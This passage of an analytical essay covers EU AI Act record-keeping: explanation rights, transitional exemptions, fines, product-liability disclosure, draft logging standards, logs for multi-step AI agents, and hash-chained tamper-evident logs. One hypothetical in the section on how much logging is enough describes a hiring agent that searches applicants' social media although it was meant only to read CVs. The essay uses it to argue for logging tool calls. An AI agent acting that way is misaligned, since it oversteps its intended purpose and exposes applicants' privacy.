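Article 86 is the closest the Act comes to giving affected people a right to the logs. It lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision based on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure systems are excluded. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For application 48377, the hospital would have to say that the program scored it below the threshold and that a recruiter accepted the result. As Mahale observes, the right does not cover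 how the program produced the score.

Mahale argues that people have had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, because the article is in Chapter IX of the Act, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The duties to build logging into a system, keep the logs and give authorities access to them are in Chapter III and do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. On this account, there are sixteen months in which people can demand an explanation but nobody has to keep the records that would support it.

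Mahale is right about where the provisions are, but Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is also in Chapter III. The amended Article 113 postpones all of Article 6 except paragraph 5, on guidelines. Until December 2027, no applicable provision makes the hospital's program high-risk.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 could apply before Article 6 does, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list can be read without Article 6. Oddly, the right would then cover more systems in 2026 than in 2028, because Article 6(3)'s exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk would not yet apply.

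Article 111(2) is a further obstacle. It generally exempts systems put on the market before December 2027, which include every system in use today, until their design changes significantly. If the hospital's current program is not yet high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it, and if it is, Article 111(2) appears to exempt the hospital. No court has ruled on this, and a judge might hesitate to let a transitional rule for businesses override an individual's right. But under the text, the right to an explanation and the duty to keep logs most likely begin together, and an older system that never changes may never be subject to either.

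In the meantime, the GDPR lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions. A hospital may answer that this right doesn't apply because its recruiters make the final choice.

### Fines and lawsuits

Article 99(4) sets the maximum fine for most logging failures at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers providers that sell a high-risk system without the required logging, and providers or deployers that fail to keep their logs. The higher maximum of €35 million or 7% applies only to practices the Act bans outright. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, and the Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger firms known as small mid-caps. A small software company with a turnover of €20 million could face a fine of at most €600,000, while a company with a turnover of €2 billion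 could face €60 million. Member states decide whether and how far public bodies, including public hospitals, can be fined.

It is less clear which penalty applies to a provider that refuses to hand over logs, because Article 99(4) lists the provider's duties under Article 16 but not those under Article 21. A national authority could argue that the refusal breaches the Article 16 duty to demonstrate conformity, or rely on whatever penalty national law provides. Article 75c, however, lets the AI Office fine the operators it supervises for breaching any applicable provision. The maximum fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority's request is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A provider that submits an edited log could face only this lower maximum, unless the authority can also show that the provider failed to keep the original.

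Logs may matter more in lawsuits over injuries. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under its Article 9, if a claimant presents a plausible case and requests disclosure, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the defendant does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut that presumption.

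Under Article 10, a product is also presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's recitals expressly include products that lack the legally required means of logging their operation. Once Article 12 applies to a system that administers insulin, a patient who suffers an overdose could rely on the absence of logging instead of proving what went wrong in the software.

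The presumption is less useful if the system did record the dose and someone later deleted the entry. The patient generally has three years to sue, while the minimum retention period is six months. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted the entry no longer has it to disclose, and if the system ran on a clinic's machines, the manufacturer may never have had it. Article 9 applies only to the parties to the case, so obtaining the clinic's copy would depend on national procedure. Manufacturers still have a reason to keep logs for longer than the minimum, because an entry showing a correct dose may be their best defence.

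The rejected applicant cannot use this directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or a lost job. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems in a wider range of cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The applicant is left with equality law. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that a court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether to presume discrimination. It is an open question whether a hospital's scheduled deletion of its log would count as such a refusal.

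## How the draft standards choose events, and whether the logs will suffice

How much a log can prove depends first on which events the system recorded. Article 12 leaves most of that choice to the provider, and two draft standards should help. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, contains general technical requirements for logging in AI systems. CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links the requirements to Article 12.

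### Why there are two standards

The division follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which CEN and ISO, the international standards body, avoid developing the same standard twice. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes two layers. International committees write the technical specification, and the European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, adds the connection to EU law. In CEN's draft, that connection is Annex ZA, which matches clauses of the standard to requirements of the Act.

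The international standard would not be enough by itself. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission asks for standards in ten areas, including record-keeping, and requires the logging standard to cover every element of Article 12. CEN and CENELEC may use an international standard as a basis only if it is compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives. The Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard, for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because it defines "risk" differently from the Act.

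ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of the logging standard, has a similar weakness. It requires organisations to choose which events to log based on risk, but lets them choose the risk standard. One of its two examples is ISO/IEC 23894, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. A credit-scoring firm that followed that standard could reasonably log whatever threatens its profits. The other example is prEN 18228, the European draft on AI risk management, which concerns harm to people. CEN's logging draft incorporates prEN 18228 into its requirements and defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights.

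The drawback is that CEN's draft depends on three other documents: ISO/IEC 24970, prEN 18228 and the quality management standard EN 18286. Only EN 18286 is finished, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026. Under the Commission's request, a standard that needs another one to meet a legal requirement may not be presented as covering that requirement by itself. Providers may therefore have to wait for the whole set.

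### The timetable

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that work on the standards was significantly behind schedule. The Commission replaced its request in June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. After missing it, the two bodies agreed on a shortcut, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. If CEN uses the shortcut for the logging standard, an error pointed out in 2026 could still be in the version providers follow in 2027.

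| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest step | Final draft, by early June 2026 | Public enquiry, from 28 May 2026 |
| Forecast publication | 14 June 2027 (European version) | 30 May 2027 |

The forecasts come from a standards catalogue, and the one for ISO/IEC 24970 predates the final draft. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from Portail Qualité, listed both standards as under development in July 2026. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, still listed ISO/IEC 24970 as a project in mid-November. There is no sign that either standard had been published by early December.

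According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each harmonised standard after publication and only then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. If CEN meets its forecast, about six months will remain for the review, the citation and the providers' own preparations before the rules apply to Annex III systems. The Commission's request for the standards expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the forecast date. The Commission has already replaced the request once to allow more time, so it will probably do so again.

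In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that it was not planning common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gap.

Outsiders can do little to check the drafts in the meantime, because both are sold and only their opening pages are free. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission holds that a standard has that status only once the Official Journal has cited it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

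### ISO/IEC 24970, step by step

The free sample of ISO/IEC 24970 comes from the 2025 draft and ends in clause 6.2, on traceability. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German engineering association, summarises the later clauses of that draft. The final draft of 2026 may differ.

An organisation uses its risk assessment to decide which events the system must detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events go into the log. A system that administers insulin might detect every glucose reading, treat readings outside a safe range as relevant, and log one of them per minute until the patient's glucose returns to normal. The logging rate can change with the situation, and the draft gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack.

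The draft then sorts the triggers for logging into three groups. The entries in the right-hand column are invented.

| Trigger | Examples in the draft | Possible entry in an insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, user requests | Glucose sensor returned no reading |
| Automated monitoring | Unwanted bias, model drift, out-of-domain inputs | Average dose 15% higher than last month |
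| Human oversight | Manual intervention | Nurse halved the recommended dose |

According to VDE's summary, when an error occurs, the log must record an error code, how severe the error was and how the system handled it, including retries, fallbacks, warnings to users and recovery. If the glucose sensor fails, an investigator could then learn whether the system stopped, alerted a nurse or carried on with an old reading.

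The draft recommends timestamps but does not require them. It uses "should", which marks a recommendation in a standard, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. If an entry has a timestamp, it must be accurate enough for the type of event and the system's purpose. The draft also recommends that entries appear in the order in which events happened, where this is technically feasible. A provider relying on the logs for Article 12 would be unwise to leave out the time, since a record of an insulin dose is little help in explaining an overdose if it doesn't show when the dose was given.

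Organisations set rules on who may read, write or delete stored logs, and keep long-term only the logs they need for legal or regulatory reasons. According to VDE, outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and eventual deletion. These conditions suit a consultant or research partner, but they cannot restrict an authority's legal power to demand the logs.

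The documentation requirements may help an authority most. Where applicable, the provider must justify its criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of its timestamps, and any limits due to memory, processing power or privacy. It must also specify what the system does when the log is full. If an important event is missing from the log, the authority can check whether the provider considered including it and why it was left out.

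### What CEN's draft adds

CEN's draft uses the broad definition of traceability in EN 18286, which is the ability to trace an AI system and its history from specification to retirement. For Article 12, a note narrows this to the earlier test of whether an authority or the provider can verify from the logs that the system ran as sold and within its intended purpose.

A system can pass this test and still do harm. If a credit-scoring program has disadvantaged women since its first day on sale, perfect logs would show that it was running as sold. The draft deals with such cases separately, in clauses on events that help in analysing hazardous situations. The definition also leaves out the people affected by a decision and deployers, although one purpose of Article 12 is to help deployers monitor the system. The Commission's request forbids standards from defining terms in ways that contradict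 the Act's intent, so a court could still read "traceability" more broadly than CEN does.

The provider must next decide how much traceability its system needs. CEN has it compare the characteristics of each hazardous situation it has identified with a table of "traceability levels". Under the first row, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify and attribute it. For software that looks for tumours in scans, a missed tumour might be discovered only after two years, so six months of logs would be far too short. However, the row applies only to hazards the provider has identified. Following it would also create no presumption of conformity with the retention duty in Article 19, because that presumption covers only Articles 8 to 15. An authority could still use the row as a benchmark for an "appropriate" period.

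If a standard's definition differs from the Act's, the Commission's request gives priority to the Act. That rule does not settle whether CEN's "life cycle" covers more than the Act's "lifetime", because the Act defines neither term.

Clause 5.3.2 is headed "Continual reassessment of events to log". According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, this is necessary because developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, and what is important can change as users and conditions change. For example, the provider of an insulin system might discover after a year that most dangerous doses come after a certain brand of sensor is replaced. It would then need to start logging replacements, but earlier incidents would remain hard to explain.

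The free sample breaks off in the first row of the table of traceability levels. Only buyers can read the rules on reassessment, storage, log protection, events for each purpose and instructions for use, along with a second table, listed in CEN's contents as "Summary of events to log". That second table could matter a great deal, because a standard that relies on each provider's view of risk will have difficulty meeting the Commission's checklist unless it also names some events that everyone must log. The checklist calls for wording that leaves "no room for arbitrary choices", and the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the Commission's main concerns when it reviewed the draft AI standards in February 2025.

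### Logs of AI agents

An AI agent uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, often calling other models or tools such as databases. A hiring agent might check an applicant's diploma in a register, use a second model to summarise the CV, compare the summary with the job description and write to the applicant. An error in the first step can affect all the later ones, so the log needs an entry for each call and a way to connect the entries.

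*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* argues that unconnected log entries may not support human oversight, a concern that is especially relevant to agents. The ISO/IEC draft requires systems to make it possible to link events, but only if the links are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. The first two conditions will usually hold for an agent that makes decisions about people, so disputes are likely to be about feasibility.

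Feasibility is hardest to show when agents from several organisations contribute to a decision because, as Mahale points out, each organisation may hold only part of the record. If a hospital's agent asks a university's agent to confirm a diploma, both agents must log the same request number, and their clocks must agree. If the university's clock is two seconds slow, its answer may appear to come before the question. If the university deletes its log after six months while the hospital keeps its own for two years, nobody can find out after the deletion why the university's agent gave a wrong answer. The ISO/IEC draft requires documentation of interfaces with other systems, but the university's agent may not be high-risk and may have no logging duty.

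*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion between people and AI systems over who is responsible for what. The usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, it argues, does not capture this confusion. The paper's proposed format would also record transfers of authority, the system's declared and actual roles, checks by a person, attempts to correct misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. In the hiring case, such a log could show that the agent was officially an adviser but that recruiters had accepted all of its last 300 recommendations.

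The paper's only evidence is an invented hiring workflow and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about a chatbot that misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The passenger won with the help of a screenshot, so the case only weakly supports the need for more detailed internal logs. The ISO/IEC draft already covers part of the gap, since it defines transfers of control and treats human oversight as a trigger for logging. Still, a log entry showing that a recruiter clicked "accept" does not establish that the recruiter read the CV, and the paper is right that few conventional logs would help establish this.

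### Can a log identify the step that caused a decision?

Even a complete list of calls may not be enough to identify the call that decided the outcome. Mahale gives a four-step example in which a common measure of a step's effect has the same value, −0.50, for a decisive step and an irrelevant one. Mahale concludes that the log must also contain the randomness the system used.

A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Anna and Ben have equal scores, and one interview place remains. Anna applied first, but the agent sorts the list and puts Ben on top. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the first name if the number is below 0.50 and the second name otherwise. It draws 0.30, so Ben gets the place. The agent also reformats both phone numbers, which doesn't affect the result.

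To measure the effect of a step, an investigator could remove it, rerun the agent many times and compare the average result with the actual one. A rejection counts as 1 and an interview as 0, so the actual result is 1, because Anna was rejected. With new random numbers, Anna is rejected half the time whichever step is removed, so the effect of each step is 0.50 − 1 = −0.50. If the investigator reuses the original random number, 0.30, the results differ.

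| Step removed | Effect with new random numbers | Effect with the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the list | −0.50 | −1 |
| Reformatting phone numbers | −0.50 | 0 |

Without the sorting, the same draw would have picked Anna. The log must contain the 0.30 for anyone to discover this.

The logic is sound, but no one knows how often it matters in practice. Mahale constructed the example and did not run the planned test on a live system. Recording the randomness is easy when the provider's own software makes the draw, but much harder when the provider uses another company's language model, which makes a random choice for each word on that company's servers. The provider can still log the model's answers, and an investigator can use them to replay what happened, but not to determine what would have happened without a given step.

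### How much logging is enough?

The legal reply to these criticisms is that Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and causal proof is a different and much higher standard. Anna's case partly supports this reply. An authority checking the agent for bias would look at whether the sorting lowers her chances over many runs, and it does not, because she has a 50% chance with or without it. The random number matters if Anna sues over this one decision, but Article 12 was not written mainly for such lawsuits.

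The reply is weaker against the complaints about missing calls and links. If an agent that should only read CVs starts searching applicants' social media, it is acting outside its intended purpose, and nobody could tell from the final score. Under CEN's own definition, a log without the agent's tool calls would be insufficient. For an agent, Article 12 probably requires a linked entry for every call that could affect the outcome, but not a record of every random choice.

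According to the ISO/IEC draft, logging adds complexity and cost and can slow a system down, but the draft gives no figures. For text, storage is a minor problem. If an agent makes 40 calls for each of 10,000 applicants and each entry takes up 20 kilobytes, the log is 8 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Privacy is a better reason to log less, because many of those 400,000 entries would contain parts of someone's CV. Logging application numbers instead of the text, as with the CV-ranking program, would reduce the privacy risk.

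Tamper-evident logging would add little to the storage. In its simplest form, the system computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the previous entry's hash. If anyone later changes an entry, its hash changes too, and the chain no longer matches from that point on. With a common method, each hash is 32 bytes, so the agent's 400,000 entries would need 12.8 megabytes, or 0.16% of the log. The added computing time would matter more for a device that logs thousands of sensor readings per second than for a hiring agent.

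Such a chain reveals changes but does not prevent them, and it cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. A hospital that controls the whole log could also alter an entry and recompute every later hash. To rule this out, it would have to send the latest hash to an outside body regularly, for example once a day. The ISO/IEC draft requires organisations to identify what protection their logs need, but lists checks for tampering only as something logging "can" include.

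Lawful deletion need not break the chain, because the hospital can erase the text of an old entry and keep its hash. If the entry was short, such as an application number and a score, someone might recover it by trying every likely combination until the hash matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before computing the hash, then erasing that number along with the text.
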